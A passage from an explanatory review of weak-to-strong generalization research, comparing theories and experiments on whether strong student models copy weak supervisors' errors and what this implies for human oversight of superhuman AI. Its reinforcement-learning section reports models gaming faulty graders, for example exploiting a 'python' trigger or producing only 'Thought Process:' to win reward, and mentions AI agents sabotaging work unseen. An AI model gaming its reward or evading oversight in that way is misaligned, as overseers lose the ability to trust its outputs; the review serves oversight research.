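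*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a comparable limit in linear regression. The student can average out some of the supervisor's noise, but where the supervisor's representation has a gap, the student discards information it could have learned from correct labels.

These results are compatible with those of Dong and colleagues because the supervisors fail for different reasons. A supervisor's noise passes to the student through the features they share, whereas a supervisor that lacks the student's features can't represent what the student has learned. By assumption, people overseeing superhuman AI would often lack knowledge, so theories that assume a noisy but otherwise capable supervisor describe them poorly. If a small model from the student's family covers more of the student's features than an equally accurate person does, the analysis by Xue and colleagues favors the argument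 that experiments within one family overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI.

### What a much stronger student learns

The misfit theorem relies on the student being unable to reproduce some of its supervisor's errors. A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *weak to strong generalization*, uses Bayesian reasoning to argue that students lose this protection as they become stronger. The post compares a student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn to predict the typos, and so learns from the book as if most of the typos had been corrected.

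A student can be stronger than its supervisor and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose 90% of a supervisor's answers reflect the intended behavior and 10% reflect something else. To imitate the supervisor, the student needs a hypothesis that produces the same mixture. If it only has a separate hypothesis for each kind of behavior, it will settle on the intended one, which fits the data best. The post compares imitating a supervisor to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful machine than the original. A sufficiently strong student would also have the mixed hypothesis, and with enough labels it would learn the supervisor's errors.

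A strong initial preference for the truth delays imitation of the supervisor but doesn't prevent it, given enough labels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student starts with odds of a million to one in favor of "give the true answer" over "give the supervisor's answer", and that each label multiplies the odds in favor of the supervisor's answer by 1.1 on average. The two hypotheses would be equally likely after about 145 labels. If the initial odds were only a hundred to one, it would take about 49.

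The post also observes that a student could easily imitate its supervisor if its pretraining data already contained many of the supervisor's outputs, as it would if a GPT-4 model were pretrained on text from the fine-tuned GPT-2 that later supervises it. Human supervisors are close to this case because models are pretrained on human writing, which is the worry behind imitation saliency. This supports the view that current experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI, although the post predicts that students will eventually imitate small models as well.

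To prevent this, the post proposes limiting each label's influence on the student's beliefs and making that influence shrink so that the total stays bounded. Making each update smaller without bounding the total would only slow the imitation. The author acknowledges that the formal details are rushed, and the post does not estimate how large a gap in ability or how many labels imitation would require. It establishes a plausible limit, but today's experiments could be far from it.

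Whether a student copies a supervisor's mistake can depend on when training stops as well as on what the student can represent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied a simple nonlinear student network that, given abundant data, corrected the supervisor's labels early in training but could get worse with further training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends limiting training so that the student doesn't overfit the supervisor's labels.

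### When supervisor and student have different skills

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more hopeful account in which the supervisor and student contribute different skills. In their example, holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language takes vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful everywhere. A supervisor with no relevant pretraining learns the easy skill from correct labels but not the hard one. The student already has the hard skill from pretraining and learns the easy one from the supervisor.

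They prove this for small neural networks after one training step. The student's weights become aligned with the easy skill and stay aligned with the hard one. Much more training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard skill. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a related nonlinear model, pretraining can give the student the starting point it needs, after which the supervisor's bias limits further improvement.

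In Moniri and Hassani's model, the supervisor has no pretraining to share with the student, yet the student can still combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's. This weakens the claim that gains depend on shared lineage. Human oversight could work similarly if it mostly involves eliciting what the AI already knows. But the model is a favorable case, because the supervisor's labels point the student towards the easy skill and contain no systematic misconception about it. If people misunderstood what good work looked like, the student could learn that misunderstanding just as easily.

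Moniri and Hassani also describe gains that come from regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training labels too closely. In one of their linear models, a student can outperform a supervisor that used too little regularization, but never one that used the optimal amount or more. The gain comes from correcting a flaw in the supervisor's training, and human supervisors may not have a comparable flaw. If part of the gain in current experiments comes from this kind of correction, those experiments could overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI.

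### Whether a human supervisor fits the assumptions

The misfit theorem allows any supervisor, including a human, but its conditions on the student are stricter. A superhuman model might well represent whether a piece of code works, though it is less clear that some simple combination of its features captures everything people would want from the code.

A student that can represent the truth may also be able to represent the human's errors, as a human simulator does. If training fits the human labels exactly, the misfit is zero and so is the gain. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees no improvement. Giving the student more features can make this worse, because it may then represent more of the human error that a weaker student would have filtered out.

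The student would learn only the predictable part of human error. If people guess at random whether a proof is correct, their mistakes average out over enough labels, but a preference for confident writing causes consistent mistakes that the student could learn to copy.

Suppose human labels have an error of 0.30, of which 0.10 is random and 0.20 comes from rules that the student can represent. With unlimited labels and a perfect ceiling, the student would learn only the rule-based errors, so its error would be 0.20 and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0.33. Now suppose an experiment replaces the humans with a small model whose labels also have an error of 0.30, but the student can represent only 0.12 of that 0.30. PGR would then be 0.60, and the experiment would overstate how well humans could oversee the student. If 0.25 of the 0.30 human error were random instead, PGR with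 human labels would be 0.83, and the same experiment would understate how well humans could oversee the student.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* draws a similar distinction for classification. A student can correct a wrong label if similar examples have correct ones, because it may be unable to copy the isolated mistake without getting those examples wrong too. This would help with a reviewer's occasional slips, but much less with a misconception that affects every example of a certain kind.

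The theory supports the overstating argument if people supervising superhuman AI mostly make consistent mistakes that the student can represent, and the understating argument if their mistakes are mostly random or depend on features the student doesn't use. Consistent mistakes seem the greater danger on tasks that people cannot properly evaluate, because people will probably rely on shortcuts such as how convincing an answer looks. However, most of these theorems describe linear students trained to fit their labels as closely as they can, while developers can stop training early or use a method such as the confidence loss. Researchers can test how much a language model copies its supervisor's mistakes by constructing labels with different kinds of mistakes but the same accuracy.

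## Experiments that change the supervisor's mistakes but not its accuracy

An appendix to the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues contains the most direct tests of this kind. In each comparison, students learn from sets of labels that are equally accurate but wrong about different questions. The supervisor's score and the strong ceiling stay the same, so any difference in PGR comes from how the student responds to the mistakes.

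### Predictable mistakes and random ones

The simplest test uses linear probes instead of fine-tuned language models. A linear probe is a small classifier that reaches a yes-or-no answer by weighting and adding up a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text). The language model doesn't change. Burns and colleagues extracted the activations of a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 series on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The student's probe could use every activation, while each supervisor's probe could use only some. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

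A student with all the activations can reproduce any of these supervisors exactly by giving the extra activations zero weight. In practice it came close to this. It barely outperformed its supervisors and agreed with them much more often than they were right.

Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. This time the student scored well above the accuracy of its labels. To see why, suppose that 30% of labels are wrong at random, and that the student in effect takes a majority vote among the labels of 25 similar questions with the same answer. The majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. But if the supervisor misjudges every question of that sort, all 25 labels are wrong, so the majority vote is wrong too.

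A third version added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student scored roughly as well as that supervisor had without the added errors, so the student had removed the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. A student could likewise beat human labels, and so have a positive PGR, by removing careless slips without revealing any knowledge beyond a careful person's.

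The supervisors in this test share more with the student than two models in a family normally do, because both use the activations of the same model. The negligible gain therefore fits Dong and colleagues' theory that shared features pass on mistakes and that same-family experiments understate what people could achieve. But the result fits the argument that these experiments overstate it just as well, if a superhuman model could reproduce human judgment as exactly as the student reproduced these probes.

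### Six kinds of mistake

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on six sets of labels for each dataset. One set came from a small model. For the other five, they started with correct labels and flipped as many as the small model had got wrong.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | The ones a real small model got wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | Those for the longest prompts |
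| Shortest prompt | Those for the shortest prompts |
| Ceiling unconfident | Those where the ceiling model is least confident |
| Ceiling confidently correct | Those where the ceiling model is right and most confident |

PGR varied widely with the kind of mistake, although all six sets of labels had the same accuracy. One reason may be that students learned some kinds of mistakes more readily than others. When trained on the small model's labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes. This happened much faster with the longest-prompt labels, presumably because "wrong when the prompt is long" is an easy rule to learn. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

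The last two sets in the table also differ in how much their errors overlap with the ceiling model's. The ceiling model is more likely to be wrong where it is unsure, so flipping those labels tends to produce shared mistakes, while flipping labels where it is confidently correct produces no shared mistakes. If overlap alone determined the gain, the "confidently correct" set would be one of the best to learn from. But comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because they may also differ in how easily a student can learn their mistakes.

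None of the six sets came from humans. Burns and colleagues warned that random noise, which is easy to generalize from, is very different from the mistakes people would make when supervising superhuman models. Human mistakes could combine several of these patterns. A rater who loses track of long texts makes mistakes that depend on length, while one who clicks the wrong button makes a nearly random mistake. The mix affects how useful the supervisor is to the student, and it can't be inferred from accuracy. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they were more structured.

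### The same mistakes, made trivial to copy

Sets of labels with different mistakes can differ in both overlap and imitability. In one test, Burns and colleagues changed only imitability by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt, because the supervisor was still wrong about the same questions.

Greater overlap therefore cannot explain why average PGR fell almost to zero, so this test is the clearest evidence that easily imitated mistakes can erase the gain on their own. The confidence loss still improved results on several tasks, although its average PGR was also close to zero.

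A stated opinion can mislead a model even when training does not reward agreement with it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. Each prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They then used methods that need no labels, or only labels from a much easier task, to try to find out which solution the model considered correct. The character's opinion made these methods less accurate. In another test, with statements from a fact-checking website, most methods picked up a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was true.

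These results support the premise that a person's opinion can be more prominent inside a model than the truth, which is part of the argument that current experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI. They also suggest that doing without human labels would not fully avoid the problem. However, the prompt stated the character's opinion, so the model did not have to infer it.

### Overfitting to weak labels

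Real weak labels are harder to copy than a sentence in the prompt, but students still learn some of the mistakes in them. On the reward modeling task, students only slightly larger than their supervisors usually improved throughout training, while much larger students often improved at first and then got worse, well before they had seen every example once. These larger students were learning their supervisor's mistakes as a general pattern, not memorizing particular training examples as in the usual kind of overfitting. With unlimited labels, plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

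To measure how much overfitting to the weak labels hurt students, Burns and colleagues evaluated each student at the point in training when it did best on the correct answers. This is cheating, because it requires correct labels. It raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. Choosing the point by agreement with the weak labels, which is allowed, recovered only about a third of the 15 points. The confidence loss reduced overfitting on the language tasks. For the largest gaps between supervisor and student, cheating gave a PGR about 15 points higher than the allowed method under plain training, but only about 5 points higher with the confidence loss.

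Other researchers have found similar overfitting. When Oh and colleagues trained their small nonlinear student until it fit every weak label, its error rose almost to the supervisor's. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found overfitting in three series of language models learning mathematics. They argue that discarding wrong labels is not enough, because the remaining questions can be a poorer set, and a student trained on them can do badly on hard questions. Improving both the labels and the questions raised PGR, in some cases to 1. Liu and colleagues had some success in reducing mistakes caused by misleading cues. After the usual weak-to-strong training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, which consistently improved results across ten pairs of models.

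PGR therefore depends on how long training lasts and how many labels it uses. An experiment that stops early could overstate what a student would achieve after much longer training on human labels, even if human mistakes were as easy to copy as the small model's.

A student model that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still represent the right answers internally. On a selection of language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's activations, and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, although the probes needed correct labels to find them.

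### Why larger students copy fewer mistakes

The largest students overfit most visibly, yet they copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Both can be true if a large student far outperforms its supervisor early in training and then loses only part of that lead. The tendency to copy less was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when Burns and colleagues compared the models' probabilities rather than just their yes-or-no answers. They did not stop training early in this comparison, so early stopping cannot explain the tendency.

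Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, and they cite earlier research in which models struggled to match other models' predictions despite having enough capacity. If they are right, today's largest students are partly protected from learning their supervisors' errors. A superhuman model skilled at predicting people would lack that protection, so the researchers warn that current results may be inflated.

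Larger students also make fewer mistakes of their own, which accounts for at least part of the pattern. Students that copy their supervisors less are not always more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students became worse at imitating their supervisors, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

More recent models still differ widely in how much weak labels cost them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used the smallest models in two families to label multiple-choice questions for larger ones. They compared plain training on these labels with training on correct ones:

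| | OLMo2 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3 0.6B supervising 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| Share of the improvement from correct labels that weak labels achieved | 12% | 87% |
| PGR | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The OLMo2 student has a PGR of 0.83 even though it learned almost nothing from weak labels, because it was already far better than its supervisor before training. PGR can therefore hide most of the damage from wrong labels. When the researchers kept only the labels that a separate network rated as likely to be correct, the student reached 80.9%. But filtering changes the accuracy of the labels, so this result shows how much harm the mistakes do overall, not which kind of mistake is worst.

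### Real model errors against random errors

Random mistakes are not always easier to learn from than a model's mistakes. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and captions, with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same error rate. The students were image classifiers that also received some expert labels. The researchers scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

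| Task | Share of labels wrong | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples | 27.2% | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Eight types of skin lesion | 20.5% | 0.59–0.74 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Fifteen labels for chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.62–0.63 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the tissue samples, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels reached almost exactly the same AUC as BiomedCLIP, 0.84, as they would if they had copied it. On the skin images, part of the difference probably arose instead because BiomedCLIP judged only whether a lesion was malignant, so its labels could not distinguish all eight types.

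The order reverses for the chest X-rays because most of the conditions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition. Randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels would leave about 14 true positives and 277 false ones. BiomedCLIP only distinguished abnormal X-rays from normal ones, but its labels still gave the student some information about most of the conditions. Human slips could do similar damage when overseers are looking for something rare, such as occasional sabotage by an AI agent. The language tasks in the 2023 experiments had roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, so they would not reveal this problem.

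These students had at most 89 million parameters, compared with BiomedCLIP's 400 million, so they were not stronger models in the usual sense. They also came from outside its model family. The experiment shows that a student can copy a labeler's systematic errors without sharing its family, but it doesn't show whether sharing a family makes copying more or less likely.

A supervisor and student are most closely related when they are the same model. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learned to add longer and longer numbers by training on its own answers. It still learned well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers, but its own mistakes did more harm than random ones at similar accuracy. This tolerance for random errors would not extend to yes-or-no questions with 80% wrong labels. Random wrong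 sums rarely agree with one another, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the model would consistently be trained towards the opposite of the truth.

*SIMIT* (2026) studies models that learn from their own answers about images. It measures both the share of wrong labels and how often those labels fall on questions the model already gets wrong, where they reinforce the model's own mistakes. The second measure would be useful for comparing human labels with a small model's if it also counted the questions a supervisor left unanswered.

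### Mistakes that a student can seek out

In the experiments with fixed labels, the student cannot affect which mistakes it is trained on. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader rewards the ones it accepts, so the model can learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

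Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with a grader that gave the wrong reward on 40% of questions, and 75.9% after training with a reliable grader. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong.

A grader's mistakes are more dangerous when the model can trigger them. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a grader for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a reliable grader. When the grader instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A grader with this kind of flaw can look accurate at the start of training because the model rarely produces the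 trigger, so two graders with the same initial accuracy are not necessarily equally safe to learn from.

RLHF puts the same kind of pressure on human judgment, through a reward model trained on people's preferences. A superhuman model might find ways of writing that reliably win approval for bad work, and experiments with fixed labels would then overstate how well humans could oversee it. But small models may be easier to exploit than people. In another study covered by the review, a model was trained against an AI grader until 94% of its answers were just the phrase "Thought Process:", because the grader accepted it. Few people would accept such an answer, so reinforcement learning experiments with a small model as the grader could understate what human graders would achieve.

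## Gains compared across pairs of similar and dissimilar models

Labels with artificial errors show how a student responds to different kinds of mistakes, but finding out which mistakes a related model makes requires real supervisors, some from the student's family and some from other developers. Goel and colleagues trained students on labels from both kinds of supervisor. Their results are the main evidence for the view that same-family experiments understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI.

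### A measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If two models each have 90% accuracy and their errors are unrelated, they will still be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A measure of shared mistakes therefore has to remove the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Error consistency, a measure from research on image classifiers, does this:

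error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the high-overlap supervisor and the fully elicited student are both right or both wrong on 79% of questions. If their errors were independent, their accuracies would produce 64% agreement, so their error consistency is (0.79 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.42. The low-overlap supervisor's error consistency with the student is 0.

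Goel and colleagues adapted this into Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It uses the same fraction, but works with the probabilities that the models assign to each answer:

- **Observed agreement** is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. The result is then an average over all questions.
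- **Expected agreement** is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer and k is the number of options.

Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. Each gives 90% probability to the answer it prefers, and each prefers the wrong answer on one question. Both give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7, so expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If they are wrong about the same question, observed agreement is 0.82 and CAPA is 0.24/0.42, or 0.57. If they are wrong about different questions, observed agreement falls to 0.50 and CAPA is −0.19.

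The two models in the first case are identical, yet their CAPA is well below 1 because neither is certain of its answers. A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models make different mistakes or that at least one of them is unsure. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, but this doesn't matter in weak-to-strong experiments with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. On those tasks, Goel and colleagues found that CAPA added little to error consistency.

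### Twelve pairs on fifteen tasks

The experiment used four supervisors with one to three billion parameters and three students with seven to nine billion. Goel and colleagues trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks from the 2023 experiments, for 180 training runs. They used EleutherAI's code and trained every student with the confidence loss. They measured CAPA between each supervisor and student before the weak-to-strong training, and then how much the training raised the student's accuracy.

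Students gained more on tasks where they had less in common with their supervisors. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and the gain was −0.85, so similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains. But more similar pairs also tend to have a smaller accuracy gap, and a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is much more accurate than it is. When Goel and colleagues controlled for this gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

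The average accuracies were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the fully elicited student got right | 89.2% |

These averages imply a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46. Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling is too low, because a student could in principle combine all its knowledge with all its supervisor's. The same student would have recovered only 33% of the gap to their higher ceiling of 89.2%.

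### How much the supervisor's own knowledge contributes

To separate elicitation from complementary knowledge, Goel and colleagues divided the test questions into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the fully elicited student were right. They then checked how often the student trained on weak labels was right in each group. The share of questions in each group is not in their summary, but it follows from the average accuracies above:

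| Who was right | Approximate share of questions | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Only the fully elicited student | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% |

The student's success in the second group must come from elicitation, because the supervisor's answers were wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute success in the third group to knowledge the supervisor passed on. The third group is so small that it adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the student's accuracy, while the second group adds about 7.2.

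Chance may account for some of those 1.2 points and much of the 12.2% in the last group, because fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the correct labels changed about 11% of its answers.

These rates also give a rough estimate of how much less overlap would help. Suppose the supervisor and the fully elicited student share 100 fewer mistakes but keep the same accuracies. Each then gets 100 more questions right that the other gets wrong. At the measured rates, the student trained on weak labels gains 30.0 correct answers on the questions that were previously shared mistakes. It loses 25.3 on the questions that both models previously got right, because the supervisor's labels there are now wrong. The net gain is about five.

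In the earlier example, removing 75 shared mistakes raised PGR by 0.07 when the calculation used only the two rates for conflicts, but by about 0.02 with all four measured rates. The calculation assumes that new disagreements would resolve at the same rates as existing ones, which may be wrong because questions both models used to get wrong are probably harder than average. Still, the result suggests that overlap alone has a small effect in this experiment, even though its correlation with the gain looks large.

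The student was also no better at choosing between the two answers on the questions it had trained on. It was right on 56% of the training questions that only the fully elicited student got right and 59% of those that only the supervisor got right. It therefore agreed with the fully elicited student 56% of the time when that model was right and 41% of the time when that model was wrong, compared with 72% and 58% on new questions. The student agreed with its supervisor much more often on the training questions, but the difference between the two figures was about 15 points on both sets of questions.

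### Why the correlation says little about family

The correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than model families. Goel and colleagues fitted a separate line for each pair of models across the 15 tasks, so every point on a line comes from the same two models. They also observed that similarity depends mostly on the task and hardly varies between pairs working on the same task. Something about the tasks could therefore cause both low similarity and large gains.

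One possible confounder is how well the student does before training. If a student's answers are close to random at first, its CAPA with any supervisor will be close to zero, whatever their families, and the student will also have the most room to improve. Controlling for the accuracy gap removes some of this effect, but possibly not all of it.

Goel and colleagues measured gains from the student's own starting score, whereas PGR measures them from the supervisor's score. The two can rank tasks in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

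| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55% | 85% |
| Supervisor | 80% | 88% |
| Student after training | 82% | 90% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% | 92% |
| Gain over the student's starting score | 27 points | 5 points |
| PGR | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A negative correlation between similarity and the first kind of gain therefore doesn't establish that similarity lowers PGR.

The argument that same-family experiments understate human oversight is also about mistakes the student still makes when fully elicited. CAPA was measured before elicitation, when students were 11 points less accurate on average, so it includes many mistakes that training on correct labels would have removed. CAPA also doesn't measure imitability, which Li and Cai showed, for linear models, can differ between supervisors with the same average error.

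The choice of supervisors could also have affected the result. Goel and colleagues tested three more, including Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but dropped them because they made students worse on some tasks. These supervisors were less accurate than the students were before training. The remaining supervisors were on average four points more accurate than their students before training. People won't have that advantage if a superhuman model is already better than they are at the task.

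Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation. Establishing it would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

### The three same-family pairs

Three of the 12 pairs share a family: Gemma 2 2B and 9B from Google, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B from Alibaba, and Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. The fourth supervisor, Microsoft's phi-2, has no relative among the students. If phi-2 is left out, each supervisor teaches one student from its own family and two from other families. Each supervisor and each student then has equal weight in the same-family and cross-family averages, so a generally good supervisor or student cannot skew the comparison.

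An appendix lists how each student resolved conflicts between its supervisor and its fully elicited counterpart. Averaging those figures gives:

| Student's accuracy | Same family (3 pairs) | Different families (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, only the fully elicited student right | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| New questions, only the supervisor right | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| Training questions, only the fully elicited student right | 55.1% | 56.1% |
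| Training questions, only the supervisor right | 60.8% | 58.8% |

On new questions, the differences are less than one percentage point. The choice of student matters far more. When only the supervisor was right, Gemma students were right 46% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen students.

On the training questions, students adopted slightly more of their supervisor's answers, both right and wrong, when the two models came from the same family. This is what we would expect if a shared family makes labels easier to learn from and mistakes easier to copy. But there were only three same-family pairs, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

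The Llama pair is the most closely related because Llama 3.2 3B inherited some of its weights from Llama 3.1 8B. With the Llama supervisor, the Llama student correctly answered 73.4% of the new questions that only its fully elicited counterpart got right and 41.7% of those that only the supervisor got right. With the Gemma and Qwen supervisors, the figures were about 72% and 40%. This slight advantage goes against the idea that closely related supervisors are worse, though the Llama supervisor was also larger than the other two.

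These figures measure how students resolve disagreements, not how many there are, so a shared family could still lower gains by reducing that number. The reduction was probably small in this experiment because similarity hardly varied between pairs on the same task. In separate work on 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, so even unrelated models may make fairly similar mistakes.

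### Supervisors from other developers

The EleutherAI replication found positive PGR on all 21 informative datasets, but it tested only one pair of models, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It measured performance by AUC instead of accuracy, and the size of the gains varied a lot between datasets. Training stopped early, when the student best matched held-out weak labels, so choosing the stopping point did not require correct answers.

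Burns and colleagues had also obtained gains when AlexNet supervised DINO, a much newer and unrelated image model. These results rule out the claim that students can generalize only from the labels of a related model, which is the strongest form of the argument that same-family experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI. A weaker form, that shared origins make the gains larger, could still be true.

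EleutherAI also tested a supervisor and student with the same pretrained weights. After training the Llama student, the team used it to relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels, which were better than Qwen's. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve performance. This fits the view that a supervisor with the same knowledge as its student can teach it little. But it could also mean that the first round of training had already brought out most of what the student knew, which is how EleutherAI interprets its results overall.

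*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) found that labels from unrelated models can do considerable harm. It used small versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon to supervise OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. In one task, the supervisors answered questions in the style of a pirate, and the students had to learn the style without losing accuracy. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon replied like a pirate but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

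After plain training on such answers, the students picked up the style but became much less accurate. Similarly, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on solutions to mathematical word problems from the three supervisors used for that task often made it substantially worse than it had been before.

Somerstep and colleagues developed a method called refinement. They put a few of the supervisor's answers into the prompt as examples, and the untrained student inferred from them what kind of answer was wanted. The student then wrote its own answers to the remaining training questions and trained on those instead of the supervisor's. When the examples were in pirate style, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer "Paul Newman" in that style too. Refinement also improved its mathematics, though GPT-4o mini gained little.

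They compared refinement with two approaches based on the 2023 paper. One was staged training, in which the supervisor taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then taught GPT-4o mini. The other approximated the confidence loss by training GPT-4o mini on both the supervisor's answer and its own answer to each question. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, GPT-4o mini received these scores out of 10 on questions that test truthfulness:

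| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Staged training | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Training on both answers | 7.9 | 2.4 |

Staged training, in which Llama taught GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo then taught GPT-4o mini, gave the worst content score. GPT-4o mini picked up mistakes that GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned from Llama, even though OpenAI developed both GPT models.

Somerstep and colleagues measured success differently from EleutherAI, so their seemingly contradictory results are not directly comparable. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the trained student outperforms the same student with no weak supervision. Their students were already capable assistants, so weak labels could make them worse but still better than their supervisors, giving a positive PGR. The tasks also differed, since EleutherAI's students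 learned yes-or-no answers and Somerstep's learned to write whole responses. Because of these differences, and because no small OpenAI model served as a supervisor for comparison, the fall in accuracy cannot be attributed to the lack of a shared family.

The results count against the hope that mistakes made by a supervisor from a different model family will be hard for a student to copy. Somerstep and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, using a linear model in which the student can represent the supervisor's systematic error exactly, so plain training passes all of it on. Human supervisors also come from outside the student's family, but this alone would not prevent a student from learning their mistakes.

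### One paper with both kinds of pair

Uzunoğlu and colleagues mostly used pairs from one family, but also tested Google's Gemma 3 1B as a supervisor for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The students learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, with the supervisor's answers serving as the answer key. The results with unfiltered labels were:

| | Qwen3 1.7B supervising 4B | Qwen3 1.7B supervising 8B | Gemma 3 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B |
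|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.3% | 4.3% | 43.5% |
| Student before training | 10.9% | 18.9% | 45.8% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 19.6% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 22.9% | 27.4% | 51.7% |
| Share of the improvement from correct labels that weak labels achieved | 73% | 84% | −47% |
| PGR | 0.82 | 0.94 | −0.07 |

The model pairs differ in much more than family, so this result supports the view that a shared family inflates gains less strongly than it first appears to. The Qwen students took a hard competition test, while the Llama student took an easier one. The Qwen students were also well ahead of their supervisor before training, whereas Llama was barely ahead of Gemma.

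The choice of student is probably the most serious problem. Earlier research found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics through reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues included the Llama student to check whether their results depended on this. If a Qwen student would improve with almost any supervisor, its high PGR is weak evidence that it benefits from a Qwen supervisor in particular.

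Their main method filters labels with a network they call a "trust function", which takes as input the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer. They train it to recognize correct answers using a separate dataset with correct labels, such as easier mathematics problems.

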